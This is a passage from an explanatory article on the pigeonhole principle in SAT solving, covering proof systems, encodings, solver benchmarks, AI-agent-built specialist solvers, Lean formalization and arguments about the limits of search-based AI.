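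G describes a supposed resolution refutation of F with a fixed number of lines. Its variables record which literals each line contains and which earlier lines it comes from. A satisfying assignment for F gives a short refutation of G, because it makes the clauses of F true, and therefore every line derived from them, including the empty clause, which is impossible. If F is unsatisfiable, it has no such assignment, but it does have a tree-shaped refutation with 2ᵛ⁺¹ − 1 lines, where v is its number of variables. A clause that mentions only a few lines of the supposed short refutation does not contain enough information to distinguish it from a piece of this much longer one.

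Slower general methods exist. Atserias and Müller mention an algorithm that takes time v^O(√(v log s)) on formulas with three literals per clause, and a quasipolynomial-time algorithm for tree-like resolution.

Stronger systems have shorter proofs, but those proofs are no easier to find in general. *Automating Cutting Planes is NP-Hard* (Göös, Koroth and colleagues, 2020) proves the corresponding theorem for cutting planes, the system with the short counting proof. For Frege and extended Frege systems, the evidence comes from cryptography. Suppose extended Frege has a short proof that no encrypted message c can encode both 0 and 1. If c encodes 0, substituting the secret values used to encrypt it turns this proof into a short refutation of "c encodes 1". An algorithm that quickly found short proofs could find that refutation without knowing the secret values, and so break the encryption.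 Krajíček and Pudlák used this kind of argument to show that extended Frege is not automatizable if RSA encryption is secure.

For Frege systems of constant depth, nobody has proved that proof search is NP-hard for CNF formulas. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (Arteche, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026) shows why the method for resolution does not carry over directly. In resolution, a short proof that a formula F has no short refutation exists only if F is satisfiable. Systems at least as strong as depth-2 Frege also have short proofs of such statements about unsatisfiable formulas, so a short proof does not imply that F is satisfiable.

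These theorems apply to methods that must work on every formula, so they do not imply that the pigeonhole formula's short proofs are hard to find. A program can print Cook's refutation for any n. In resolution, however, even a perfect search would need exponential time to write the refutation down.

### Pigeonhole formulas in two encodings

*On Tackling the Limits of Resolution in SAT Solving* (Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva, 2017) compares several kinds of solver on 46 pigeonhole formulas with 5 to 100 pigeons, each written in two ways. The first uses the ordinary "not both" clauses. The second uses sequential counters, which add variables sᵢ for each hole, where sᵢ means that one of the first i pigeons is in it. Three kinds of clause are then enough: if pigeon i is in the hole, sᵢ is true; if sᵢ is true, so is sᵢ₊₁; and if sᵢ is true, pigeon i+1 is not in the hole. For 100 pigeons,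 this takes 296 clauses per hole instead of 4,950.

The table shows how many of the 46 formulas each solver refuted within 30 minutes.

| Solver | Method | "Not both" clauses | Sequential counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | CDCL | 7 | 13 |
| Lingeling | CDCL with cardinality detection | 29 | 11 |
| Lingeling, detection off | CDCL | 7 | 11 |
| cdcl-cuttingplanes | pseudo-Boolean | 6 | 6 |
| CPLEX | integer programming | 46 | 46 |
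| MSCG | core-guided MaxSAT, dual-rail encoding | 46 | 46 |
| OpenWBO | core-guided MaxSAT, dual-rail encoding | 10 | 15 |
| Eva | MaxSAT resolution, dual-rail encoding | 46 | 40 |
| LMHS | hitting-set MaxSAT, dual-rail encoding | 46 | 46 |

### Why a solver with inequalities may still not count

A pseudo-Boolean solver follows the same loop of decisions, propagation and conflict analysis as a CDCL solver, but its constraints are linear inequalities, as in the cutting planes proof system. Even so, cdcl-cuttingplanes did slightly worse than Glucose when it received the pigeonhole formula as clauses.

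The reason is how these solvers combine constraints. Conflict analysis adds two inequalities only when a variable cancels. Two clauses x + A ≥ 1 and (1 − x) + B ≥ 1, where A and B are sums of other literals, give A + B ≥ 1. If a literal occurs in both A and B, its coefficient becomes 2, and the solver reduces it to 1. The result is the clause that resolution would derive, so the right-hand side never rises above 1.

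The counting proof begins by adding a1 + b1 ≤ 1, a1 + c1 ≤ 1 and b1 + c1 ≤ 1. No variable cancels, so conflict analysis does not take this step. In *In Between Resolution and Cutting Planes*, Vinyals, Elffers and colleagues (2018) call cutting planes "essentially just resolution" on clauses if every addition must cancel a variable and the solver reduces coefficients by saturation instead of division.

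The difficulty disappears if someone supplies the limit for each hole as a single inequality. For PHP(2), the solver can then proceed as follows:

- subtracting a1 + b1 + c1 ≤ 1 from a1 + a2 ≥ 1 gives a2 − b1 − c1 ≥ 0;
- adding b1 + b2 ≥ 1 gives a2 + b2 − c1 ≥ 1;
- adding c1 + c2 ≥ 1 gives a2 + b2 + c2 ≥ 2, which contradicts the limit for hole 2.

Because every step cancels a variable, the restricted rule can count pigeons across holes but can't derive the limit for each hole from constraints on pairs of pigeons. Elffers and Nordström (2020), in *A Cardinal Improvement to Pseudo-Boolean Solving*, call this dependence on the input a critical flaw, because users may not know that writing the same condition differently can make an exponential difference.

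CPLEX, a commercial integer-programming solver, also received only the clauses, written as inequalities, and it refuted every formula in both encodings. This is probably because such solvers routinely merge pairwise conflicts into "at most one" inequalities, called clique cuts. But CPLEX refuted none of the 84 parity formulas in the same experiment, which are also hard for resolution.

### Rebuilding "at most one" from pairs

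Cardinality detection derives the missing inequalities from the clauses as cardinality constraints, which limit how many of a set of literals may be true. Armin Biere and colleagues described two ways to find such constraints in 2014. The syntactic method starts with one clause, such as ¬a1 ∨ ¬b1, and looks for a third variable that conflicts with both a1 and b1. In PHP(n), that variable must place another pigeon in hole 1. Repeating the search adds every pigeon and produces the constraint that hole 1 holds at most one.

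The order of the clauses makes no difference here, because the search ends with the same set of pigeons whichever pair in a hole it starts from. Renaming the variables makes no difference either, but changing the encoding does. Detection raised Lingeling's total from 7 to 29 on the ordinary formula but added nothing with sequential counters, because that encoding contains no "not both" clauses to match.

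The semantic method sets a variable to true and runs unit propagation to see what follows, instead of examining the form of the clauses. With sequential counters, putting pigeon i in a hole makes sᵢ and all later counter variables true, which keeps every later pigeon out. Propagation also makes sᵢ₋₁ and all earlier counter variables false, which keeps every earlier pigeon out, so the solver recovers all the missing pairs. However, finding "at most k" constraints this way means testing groups of k literals, which quickly becomes too slow as k grows.

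Elffers and Nordström avoid the separate tests by using the propagation the solver already does. If x₁ forces y and z to be true, and y and z together force x₂ to be false, the solver can trace x₂ back to x₁ and record the clause ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂. It records at most one such clause for each propagated literal, and only if the clause is short. When a short clause later takes part in a conflict, the solver tries to extend it to a larger cardinality constraint, testing the most active variables first. Because this happens throughout the search, the solver can find constraints that follow from learned clauses as well as those in the original formula.

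Recording everything did not work because the extra clauses slowed each step and increased the number of conflicts. Elffers and Nordström therefore keep a clause active only if it combines with other recorded clauses into a constraint requiring at least two true literals. Their solver beat existing CDCL and pseudo-Boolean solvers on many constructed formulas and was the only one to solve some SAT Competition formulas.

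In both methods, the designer has the solver look for counts, and the solver identifies what to count. This works only if each thing to be counted is represented by a single literal. In the binary encoding, no single literal means "pigeon 3 is in hole 5", so a detector cannot write the limit for hole 5 as a cardinality constraint over the formula's literals.

### Counting violated clauses with the dual-rail encoding

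Ignatiev and colleagues used another method, which changes the problem but needs no search for "at most one" constraints. MaxSAT is the problem of finding the largest number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy. In their version, an assignment must satisfy all the hard clauses and as many of the soft clauses as possible.

The dual-rail encoding replaces each variable x by two variables, t(x) for "x is true" and f(x) for "x is false". A hard clause prevents both from being true. The original clauses also become hard, with x replaced by ¬f(x) and ¬x by ¬t(x). Each t(x) and each f(x) becomes a soft clause, so a formula with v variables gives 2v soft clauses. The maximum number that can be true together is v if the original formula is satisfiable, and less than v if it is not.

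PHP(2) has six variables, so it has 12 soft clauses, and if it were satisfiable, only six of them would have to be false. Pigeon A's clause becomes ¬f(a1) ∨ ¬f(a2), so at least one of f(a1) and f(a2) is false. The same holds for the other two pigeons, which gives at least three false soft clauses. In hole 1, no two of t(a1), t(b1) and t(c1) can be true together, so at least two are false, and the same holds for hole 2. At least seven soft clauses are therefore false, one more than if the formula were satisfiable. For n holes, the pigeons give at least n+1 false soft clauses and the holes at least n², so the total is at least n(n+1) + 1, one more than the number of variables.

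A core-guided MaxSAT solver can reach this total through a series of small conflicts. It finds that t(a1) and t(b1) cannot both be true, so it allows one of them to be false. Then it adds t(c1). If t(c1) is true, both of the others are false, which exceeds the limit of one, so the solver raises the limit to two. Each additional pigeon raises the limit by one. Unit propagation is enough to find each conflict, and Ignatiev and colleagues show that the calculation takes time of order n³.

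#### The order of conflicts matters

The n³ bound assumes that the solver encounters suitable conflicts in a suitable order. MSCG solved every formula in both encodings, but OpenWBO, which also uses core-guided search, solved only 10 in one and 15 in the other. The calculation above does not use the hard clauses that prevent t(x) and f(x) from both being true, and OpenWBO became faster by a few orders of magnitude when Ignatiev and colleagues removed them. Unlike someone who already knows the proof, the solver cannot identify these clauses as unnecessary here.

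LMHS succeeds partly because of CPLEX. One feature copies the entire transformed formula into an integer program, so after some initial work LMHS needs to call CPLEX only once. With that feature turned off, LMHS solved 29 of the 46 ordinary formulas instead of all of them.

The dual-rail transformation is the same for every CNF formula, and nobody has to tell the solver what the pigeons or holes are. It also worked with both encodings, so it depends less on particular clauses than Lingeling's detection does. The MaxSAT algorithm does the counting, since it already tracks how many soft clauses must be false. How much the transformation helps on other problems also depends on that algorithm. Of the 84 parity formulas, MSCG solved five and LMHS solved 44 with the transformation, while Glucose solved three without it.

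MaxSAT can also express a more informative version of the principle, that with m pigeons and n holes, at least m − n clauses must be false. *Redundancy rules for MaxSAT* (Bonacina, Buss and colleagues, 2026) gives polynomial-size proofs of this for all m > n. The proofs use a version of substitution redundancy, the rule behind symmetry steps in SAT proofs, that also tracks how many clauses are false.

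### Solvers that invent variables

Cook's short refutation depends on new variables, and several solvers add variables automatically. Luka and Vizel describe the pattern that two earlier approaches used. Given clauses l₁ ∨ A and l₂ ∨ A, which differ in one literal, the solver defines a new variable x ↔ (l₁ ∧ l₂) and replaces both clauses with x ∨ A. Solvers with extended clause learning search the clauses they learn for such pairs.

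Bounded variable addition looks for larger groups of clauses, usually before the search begins. Suppose six pigeons compete for one hole. Nine of the "not both" clauses pair one of the first three pigeons with one of the last three. The method can replace these nine clauses with six by introducing a variable x. Three clauses make x true if any of the first three pigeons is in the hole, and three more keep each of the last three out if x is true.

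Many groupings can save the same number of clauses, and the original method broke ties by the order of the variables. Haberlandt, Green and Heule found in 2023 that randomly reordering a formula could therefore make the added variables much less useful. Their structured version breaks ties by how closely the variables are connected in the formula, which makes it robust to reordering.

On the clauses of PHP(n), these patterns suggest only variables that describe a single hole, since "not both" clauses that share a literal all concern the same hole. Cook's definitions combine two holes, because they move a pigeon from hole n to the last pigeon's place in hole j. No pair of original clauses that matches the pattern suggests this move. Sequential counters already provide variables for groups of pigeons in one hole, and with them Glucose solved only 13 formulas, up from 7.

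A solver cannot refute the pigeonhole principle with a short proof if every variable it adds abbreviates a formula of polynomial size and fixed depth in the original variables. Replacing each new variable with its formula would turn a short refutation into a short Frege proof of fixed depth, which the known lower bounds rule out. A solver that adds only group variables for single holes therefore still needs exponentially long proofs. To get a short proof, it has to define new variables in terms of earlier ones, with the depth of the formulas they abbreviate increasing as n grows.

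Luka and Vizel's own program, PDRER, adds variables while verifying hardware designs. Besides the pattern above, it has one template for "exactly one of these two" and one for a half adder, the circuit that computes the sum and carry of two bits. Binary counting relies on such circuits, so the half-adder template is closer to the structure in Buss's counting proof. But people chose the templates, and the program only finds places to apply them. On hardware-verification benchmarks from 2019, 2020 and 2024, PDRER solved more problems than the standard algorithm it extends. At first, the new variables caused the program to keep relearning clauses it already had in another form, so Luka and Vizel modified the algorithm to prevent this.

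### Parity reasoning detects odd from even

In 2026, Beame and Sun extended CDCL to resolution over parities, a proof system in which each line is an OR of equations modulo 2. Their solver, Xorcle, can make a decision such as x + y = 1 without choosing a value for either variable. Its unit propagation uses linear algebra, and the clauses it learns may contain equations.

They tested it on the bijective pigeonhole formula, which requires each pigeon to be in exactly one hole and each hole to contain exactly one pigeon. For n+1 pigeons and n holes, a short parity argument shows that the formula is unsatisfiable. Summing the variables by pigeon gives n+1 and summing them by hole gives n, but one of these totals is odd and the other is even.

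The table gives the largest number of holes that each solver handled within 300 seconds, from formulas whose clauses Beame and Sun had shuffled.

| Solver | One extra pigeon | Three extra pigeons | Five extra pigeons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissat | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| CaDiCaL | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| CryptoMiniSat | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Xorcle | 27 | 11 | 11 |
| Xorcle with several features turned off | 33 | 10 | 11 |

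When there is one more pigeon than holes, Xorcle's running time appears to grow polynomially. Its designers let it express parity equations, but it finds the useful ones during the search, since it starts from ordinary clauses and has no separate routine for recognizing equations in them. CryptoMiniSat, by contrast, recognizes equations in the input and solves them by Gaussian elimination. This makes it faster than Xorcle on large parity formulas, but it did no better than Kissat on pigeonhole formulas.

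With three or five extra pigeons, a short proof exists, but Xorcle does not find it within the time limit. The difference between pigeons and holes is still odd, so the same parity argument works. Xorcle's language can express this argument, but its heuristics do not lead to it in time.

Parity reasoning is weaker than counting, however. With two extra pigeons, the two totals have the same parity, so the argument yields no contradiction. In PHP(n), a hole may be empty, so the holes do not give parity equations. Pang's exponential lower bound means that no improvement in heuristics could make Xorcle's search polynomial on PHP(n).

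### Why CDCL still dominates

A solver's running time depends on the number of steps and how long each one takes. If a step in a stronger system takes 50 times as long, the stronger solver is faster only if it needs less than a fiftieth as many steps. It easily meets this condition on pigeonhole formulas with many holes. But a formula from hardware verification may have a resolution refutation of manageable size, in which case a stronger system can save few steps.

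A CDCL solver spends most of its time on unit propagation, which is especially fast for clauses. The solver watches two literals in each clause and can ignore the clause until one of them becomes false. If an inequality requires k true literals, the solver has to watch at least k+1. With parity equations, learning that x = y can affect a clause even though neither variable has a value yet, so the solver can't tell from a newly derived equation alone which clauses to check. Xorcle also stores its equations in a form whose memory use generally grows with the square of the input size.

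A richer language also gives the solver more choices. A CDCL solver with v unassigned variables has 2v possible decisions, while Xorcle can choose among exponentially many equations. Heuristics that work for clauses may not work for equations. Restarts help many CDCL solvers, but every restart setting that Beame and Sun tried slowed Xorcle on their test formulas, and they have no theoretical explanation.

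The results on ordinary benchmarks reflect these drawbacks. On SAT Competition formulas, Elffers and Nordström found that CDCL solvers were generally much faster than their own. Xorcle solved 216 of 350 cryptographic problems and CryptoMiniSat solved 206, but Beame and Sun expect Xorcle to perform poorly on most kinds of formula in the SAT Competition.

One compromise is to look for structure before the search and leave the CDCL loop unchanged. Lingeling's cardinality detection, bounded variable addition and the symmetry breaking behind the 2026 competition winner all work this way. If preprocessing finds nothing, the solver wastes only the time it spent looking, whereas an inference rule that takes more computation slows every step of the search.

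## Can AI systems supply the missing structure?

People developed cardinality detection, symmetry breaking and parity reasoning by noticing a kind of structure and writing code to exploit it. Coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise programs, can now do this for one kind of formula at a time. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had agents write separate SAT solvers for 189 families of formulas. On one pigeonhole family, an agent's counting solver solved all 11 test formulas, while the best earlier solver solved 8.

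### How the agents built their solvers

The families come from the Global Benchmark Database, which contains 31,809 formulas from more than twenty years of SAT competitions. The formulas in a family share an origin, such as the same puzzle or verification tool. Green and colleagues gave the agent 80 percent of each family's formulas and kept the rest for testing. The agent was GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. It had two hours of working time and could submit up to ten versions of its solver. A server ran each version on both sets but returned only the results for the 80 percent, so the agent could not tune its solver to the test formulas.

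Three agents worked independently on each family, and each had to write its proofs in a different format. One used DRAT, and another used DPR, which adds propagation-redundancy steps. The third used VeriPB, which combines the linear inequalities of cutting planes with substitution-redundancy steps.

A solver got credit for an answer only if a formally verified checker accepted its proof or satisfying assignment, so nobody had to trust the agents' code.

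The agents' prompt included instructions to "reverse-engineer this family's encoding" and solve the underlying mathematical problem directly, along with suggested methods such as matching, Gaussian elimination and symmetry reduction. It also included the family's name, so the agents for the pigeonhole family did not have to recognize the principle from the clauses. They still had to work out what each variable stood for.

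### Gains across the 189 families

An average run cost $37 and took an hour and a half. For each family, Green and colleagues used results on the training formulas to pick the best of the three new solvers, or specialists, and the best of the four overall winners of the SAT Competitions from 2023 to 2026. They then compared the two. Every solver had 600 seconds per formula, and the score was PAR-2, which counts an unsolved formula as 1,200 seconds.

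The specialists' scores were lower (better) by a geometric mean factor of 12, or 5 if the scores include proof-checking time. Specialists beat the earlier winners on 121 families under both scoring methods.

A minority of families produced much of the gain. Without checking, 32 families improved by a factor of more than 1,000, so the other 157 improved by less than a factor of five on average. Performance got worse on several large families. On formulas from bit-vector problems, the best earlier solver handled 499 of 520 test formulas and the best specialist handled 341. On planning problems, the counts were 81 and 62 out of 134.

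Proof checking can also turn a gain into a loss. For one family of multiplication problems, the chosen specialist's score was 917 times better without checking but more than three times worse with it, because its proofs were quick to write but slow to check.

### Results on pigeonhole formulas

The table gives the results for the pigeonhole family, the relativized pigeonhole family and two related families. A ratio above 1 means the specialist scored better.

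| Family | Solved by best earlier winner | Specialist's proof format | Solved by specialist | Score ratio without checking | Score ratio with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeonhole | 23 of 31 | DRAT | 22 | 0.98 | 1.6 |
| | | DPR | 30 | 8.8 | 2.5 |
| | | VeriPB | 30 | 8.8 | 14 |
| Relativized pigeonhole | 8 of 11 | DRAT | 9 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| | | DPR | 9 | 1.5 | 0.72 |
| | | VeriPB | 11 | 29,400 | 335 |
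| Perfect matching | 0 of 4 | DRAT | 4 | 553,000 | 3,080 |
| | | DPR | 4 | 282,000 | 1,840 |
| | | VeriPB | 4 | 326,000 | 61,800 |
| Rooks | 0 of 6 | DRAT | 6 | 11,000 | 7.4 |
| | | DPR | 6 | 10,500 | 5.3 |
| | | VeriPB | 6 | 584 | 15 |

The claims below about individual solvers rely on another language model's summaries of their code. Green and colleagues spot-checked these summaries and found no errors.

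In the relativized version, p pigeons first choose different resting places from a larger set. Each chosen place then needs its own hole, and there are only p−1 holes. The VeriPB specialist counts the occupied places in two ways. The pigeons occupy at least p, but the holes can serve at most p−1. The specialist's score ratio implies an average running time of about 0.01 to 0.03 seconds per formula. With proof checking included, the average is at least about one second, so almost all the time goes into checking.

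The ratio for the ordinary family is lower, at 8.8, partly because both specialist solvers left one formula unsolved. The penalty for that formula adds 39 seconds to each solver's average over the 31 formulas. The family also includes variants in which holes have larger capacities or extra variables switch some conditions on and off.

The DRAT specialist for this family did no better than the earlier winners, although the DRAT format allows Cook's short proof. According to the summary, the specialist reasons about subsets and about which holes are occupied. This approach resembles Dantchev's exponentially long resolution refutation.

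For perfect matching, however, a DRAT agent produced a solver whose method is very close to Cook's proof. Each formula in this family encodes whether n+1 items can each be matched with a different one of n candidates, given a list of permitted pairs. The solver removes one item and one candidate at a time and defines new variables for the smaller problem that remains. It solved all four test formulas, while the best earlier winner solved none. The same language model apparently did not find this short construction for the other family, although the construction would also have worked on the standard formulas there.

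In the rooks family, the task is to place n+1 rooks on an n-by-n board with at most one in each row. The clauses encode the total of n+1 with a binary decision diagram, a branching chart that records how many rooks are on the squares read so far. The DRAT and DPR specialists follow this chart while recording which rows are occupied. The VeriPB specialist adds up the row limits to show that there are at most n rooks, then uses the chart to derive that there are at least n+1. Its proofs take longer to write than those of the other two solvers but much less time to check.

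Proof format matters even when an agent is free to choose the algorithm. In the sgen family, which contains exact-cover and counting problems, the VeriPB specialist solved all 26 test formulas using counting arguments. The DRAT specialist solved 11, the DPR specialist 12 and the best earlier winner 4. Each format had its own agent, so part of the difference may come from chance variation between runs.

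### From clauses back to graphs, circuits and counts

A survey of all 567 specialists, also done with language models, found that 41 percent reconstruct a graph from the clauses, 39 percent a circuit and 28 percent some counting constraints, each of which requires a different method.

Register allocation is a graph problem. A compiler has to place program values in k processor registers, and two values in use at the same time need different registers. For each value, the formula has a clause with k positive literals, one for each register. For each conflicting pair and each register, it has a clause with two negative literals. The specialist turns the positive clauses into the points of a graph and the negative clauses into its edges, then looks for k+1 points that are all connected to one another. If it finds them, k+1 values need different registers but only k exist. This is PHP(k), so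 the specialist writes a pigeonhole proof for that part of the formula.

Circuits leave a recognizable pattern too. An "and" gate, for example, appears as the three clauses of Tseitin's extension rule. A specialist for multiplication problems matches such groups of clauses to gates, puts the gates in order and works out which inputs are the digits of the two factors. It can then read the target number from the fixed output bits, factor it by ordinary arithmetic, and calculate every other variable by running the circuit. Finally, it checks the assignment against all the clauses.

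The VeriPB specialist for perfect matching recovers each "at most one" counting constraint from pairwise clauses, as Lingeling's detector does. It also follows chains of implications to recover these constraints from sequential counters, where Lingeling's detector did not help.

#### Why the longest encoding gave the fastest solver

Green and colleagues tested the effect of the encoding on pigeonhole problems in which each hole has room for two to four pigeons. The problems had 17 to 25 pigeons and six to nine holes, always with exactly one pigeon too many. They encoded each of 100 problems in seven ways and had agents build specialists for each encoding. All proofs were in DRAT, so the specialists could not simply write down inequalities.

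The naive encoding, also called pairwise, adds no variables. For a hole that holds c pigeons, it has one clause for every group of c+1 pigeons, which forbids placing the whole group in that hole. With 25 pigeons and room for four, that is 53,130 clauses per hole. The other six encodings are more compact because they use extra variables for partial counts.

The earlier competition winners did best with sequential counters and were among their slowest with the naive encoding. Among the specialists, the naive encoding gave the fastest solver and sequential counters gave one of the slowest. This is probably because the limit appears directly in the naive clauses, so an agent can easily write code to find it, whereas the extra variables in compact encodings make the pattern more complicated. Once a specialist has the limit, it does its own counting, so it doesn't need the help that compact encodings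 give a CDCL solver.

The other two benchmarks complicate this explanation. The most compact encoding produced by far the slowest specialist for decoding error-correcting codes, but the fastest for vertex cover, a graph problem. The vertex-cover formulas are about a hundred times larger, and Green and colleagues suggest that the time needed to read a formula starts to matter at that size.

### How general are the specialists?

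The agents chose methods from the published literature and combined them with fast, low-level code, but did not invent new algorithms. GPT-5.6's training data presumably included many accounts of the pigeonhole principle and its short proofs. The solvers are therefore evidence that a language model can recognize where a known argument applies and turn it into a working proof generator, which the earlier solvers could not do. They are much weaker evidence about whether the model could have found the counting argument without being trained on it.

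Some specialists also contain stored proofs or templates. One for polynomial multiplication has ready-made proofs and renames their variables to fit the input, and one for Ramsey problems, which concern colorings of graphs, has proof templates. The checker accepts these proofs, but they are weaker evidence that an agent can find structure than a method that works for every size.

Of the specialists, 97 percent first test whether a formula has the expected form. When Green and colleagues ran the top specialist for each family on all the other families, only 27 of the 189 tried to solve formulas from more than half of them. The rest mostly returned "unknown" at once. Even within a family, an unfamiliar presentation can make them fail. One graph-coloring specialist scored about 10,000 times worse than the earlier winners because the test set included a formula with renamed variables and reordered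 clauses, and the training set had none. Without that formula, it scored 14 times better. Specialists for many other families handled such shuffling well.

The gains also shrink when the solver is only one part of a larger program. Green and colleagues put specialists into five real systems and tested them on new problems. The specialists beat the built-in solvers in two systems that compare circuits, although in one of these the specialist supported only half of the new cases. In the other three systems, two program verifiers and a package manager, the specialists did not beat the best existing tools.

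Building a specialist takes hours, so it saves time only if the family of formulas is large enough. In simulations, it was the best choice for most families once there were more than 2,000 formulas to solve.

#### What the competition win means

One way around the refusals is to combine many specialized solvers. Green and colleagues built a general-purpose solver from over a hundred prototypes and report that it won "the SAT track" at the 2026 SAT Competition. This appears to mean the ranking on satisfiable formulas, since the 2024 results that Heule and colleagues presented rank solvers separately on satisfiable formulas ("Main Track SAT") and unsatisfiable ones ("Main Track UNSAT"). Another solver, satsuma-iter+kissat, won the 2026 main track overall, according to both SAtRes and the list of past winners that Green and colleagues use for their comparison.

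Under the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, solvers that AI systems wrote or tuned compete for separate awards in each track and cannot win the regular prizes. It is unclear from the phrase "the SAT track" which of these awards the prototype received. If the ranking covered only satisfiable formulas, the win is not evidence about pigeonhole proofs, since PHP(n) is unsatisfiable.

### Recovering or improving the original model

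A specialist recovers structure in order to solve formulas, but other researchers have made the recovery itself the goal. According to SAtRes, Fichte and colleagues presented work on AI agents that reverse-engineer the model behind a plain CNF formula at a workshop in Lisbon in July 2026. For PHP(n), such a model would be a short description with pigeons, holes and two conditions instead of thousands of numbered clauses.

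If the original model is still available, an agent can work on it before anyone translates it into clauses. In *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (2026), the agent receives a program written with CPMpy, a Python library for describing constraint problems, along with three small instances. It looks for unbroken symmetries and for loops that a single global constraint could replace. It then writes a new model, compares it with the original on those instances, and tries again if the new one is wrong.

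In the pigeonhole problem, a loop requiring each pair of pigeons to have different holes could become one "all different" constraint. Many constraint solvers handle this constraint with a matching algorithm, which immediately detects that n+1 variables cannot all take different values from a list of n. The solver avoids the exponential search because the constraint covers all the pigeons at once.

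A reformulated model may describe a different problem from the original. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026) checks for this by inserting the new model's answer into the original model and accepting that answer if the original still has a solution. The new model may therefore discard some solutions, which allows symmetry breaking. But an unsatisfiable problem has no solution to insert, so this test cannot confirm that n+1 pigeons don't fit into n holes. Confirming that requires a proof, which is why the specialists' checked proofs matter for the pigeonhole formula.

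### Tuning an existing solver

Several earlier AI systems improved the code of CDCL solvers instead of looking for the problem that the clauses encode. According to Green and colleagues, AutoSAT and AutoModSAT start from a simplified solver and let a language model change at most nine of its heuristics, such as its rules for choosing variables or restarting. SATLUTION and AE-Kissat-MAB also use language models to improve existing solvers, and AE-Kissat-MAB won the 2025 SAT Competition.

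Better heuristics can save a lot of time on formulas that have short resolution proofs, but Haken's bound for PHP(n) holds whatever heuristics AutoSAT finds. A system allowed to rewrite any part of a solver could in principle add a counting rule or a detector, but its results would then depend on that new form of reasoning, as the specialists' results do.

### Proofs in Lean

A specialist works for many values of n, but each proof it prints covers only one. The general argument is in the program, and no checker verifies it. For example, a specialist for chip-routing problems passed its own tests but dropped minus signs when a very long line of input crossed a memory boundary. The proof checker caught the error on a formula from another family.

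An AI system can write the general argument in Lean and have a computer check it, because Lean proofs can use definitions, quantifiers, lemmas and induction. Lean's main mathematical library already contains a proof of the pigeonhole principle, which states that every function from a finite set to a smaller one sends two different elements to the same element. Any later proof can use this theorem in a single line, for finite sets of any size.

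Language models can now write long proofs at this level. In 2026, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 formalized Braun's lower bound in Lean. The theorem covers every possible refutation of infinitely many formulas, so no finite set of clauses can express it. Even stating it in Lean requires defining a refutation. The model had to connect such definitions through a chain of lemmas, and the checker would have rejected any gap. However, the argument it formalized already existed.

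## Do these results show that low-level search cannot produce general intelligence?

The pigeonhole formula lends itself to an argument about the limits of AI:

1. A black-box searcher looks for proofs or assignments in one fixed, weak language.
2. In that language, some obvious truths have only exponentially long proofs.
3. People grasp those truths at once.
4. General intelligence therefore needs something that such a search lacks.

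A black-box searcher here is a program whose only information about a problem is the variables and clauses it receives, like a basic CDCL solver. Haken's theorem establishes premise 2 for resolution. But "search" can mean two things. Premise 1 is true of a search that must stay in the language it starts with, but the conclusion then covers few AI systems. If a search can also include new definitions, programs or languages, the conclusion would matter a great deal, but premise 1 is false.

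### How Aaronson puts the case

Aaronson's 2011 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* sets out most of this argument without accepting its conclusion. Aaronson looks for a task that people can do and computers cannot. One candidate is solving search problems with "higher-level structure", where people notice a pattern or symmetry that makes the puzzle trivial or impossible. The example is the pigeonhole formula for a number like 1,000, where a solver keeps trying placements, "oblivious to the 'global' reason why the goal can never be achieved".

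Aaronson replies that the slowness of current solvers is not enough to support a claim about machines. Anyone who bases such a claim on these patterns has to explain what the patterns are and why no polynomial-time program could detect them. The pigeonhole formula fails the second requirement, because programs already detect its pattern. Satsuma, for example, finds the interchangeable holes and adds unit clauses that settle the formula without search.

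The argument does at least concern the right quantity, the resources a program needs. John Lucas and Roger Penrose had argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a computer following fixed formal rules can never see that its own rules are consistent, whereas a human mathematician can. Aaronson replies that two people exchange only finitely many bits before one judges the other to be conscious, and 10²⁰ is a generous limit. A table listing a suitable response to every possible conversation of that length would not fit in the universe, but it is finite, so a computer could in principle behave as a person would in any such conversation. Any practical limit on machines must therefore come from time, memory or program size. Haken's theorem gives a bound on size, but only for resolution proofs, and the argument would need a similar bound for every efficient program.

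A similar argument uses the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no algorithm does better than chance when its performance is averaged over all possible problems. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that, because of this theorem, general intelligence does not exist. MIRI objects that most possible problems have no regularities at all, while the real world has many. This objection does not apply to the pigeonhole argument, because the pigeonhole formula is extremely regular.

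### McCarthy's chessboard

The point about representation is much older than Haken's theorem. In *A Tough nut for Proof Procedures*, John McCarthy (1964), one of the founders of AI research, proposed the mutilated chessboard, which dominoes cannot cover, as a test for automated provers. He observed that the problem is easy to state in first-order logic but that the usual proof "does not readily translate into predicate calculus", and he conjectured that the problem would be very difficult for programs. Dantchev and Riis (2000), in *A tough nut for tree resolution*, call the propositional version one of the earliest hard problems proposed for theorem provers.

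The usual proof depends on the colors of the squares. Each domino covers one black square and one white one, but removing two white corners leaves 32 black squares and 30 white ones. The puzzle is stated only in terms of squares and their neighbors, so a program has to introduce the coloring before it can compare the two totals.

McCarthy's conjecture was about proof procedures and did not imply that machines could never be intelligent. He later proposed a richer language as the remedy. In *The Mutilated Checkerboard in Set Theory* (2001), he described the problem in set theory, gave a short informal proof, and argued that a serious system should accept both the description and the proof. He knew of no system at the time that would accept them.

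Encoding the colors of the squares in the clauses doesn't help a resolution solver. Heule, Kiesl and Biere point out in *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* that a subset of the usual clauses can express the colors. This subset contains only the clauses that require at least one domino on each black square and at most one on each white square. The black squares are then 32 pigeons and the white squares 30 holes, with at most four holes open to each pigeon. Dropping clauses cannot shorten a resolution refutation, so the problem is no easier than before. It becomes easy for cutting planes, because that system can add up the constraints for each color. The short proof therefore needs both the concept of color and a rule of inference that can use it.

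#### A proof without colors

Heule and colleagues found another short argument, which uses neither colors nor counting. It rules out two patterns of dominoes:

- Two horizontal dominoes, one directly above the other, can give way to two vertical ones on the same four squares.
- A horizontal domino on top of two vertical ones can move to the bottom of the same six squares, with the vertical ones moving up.

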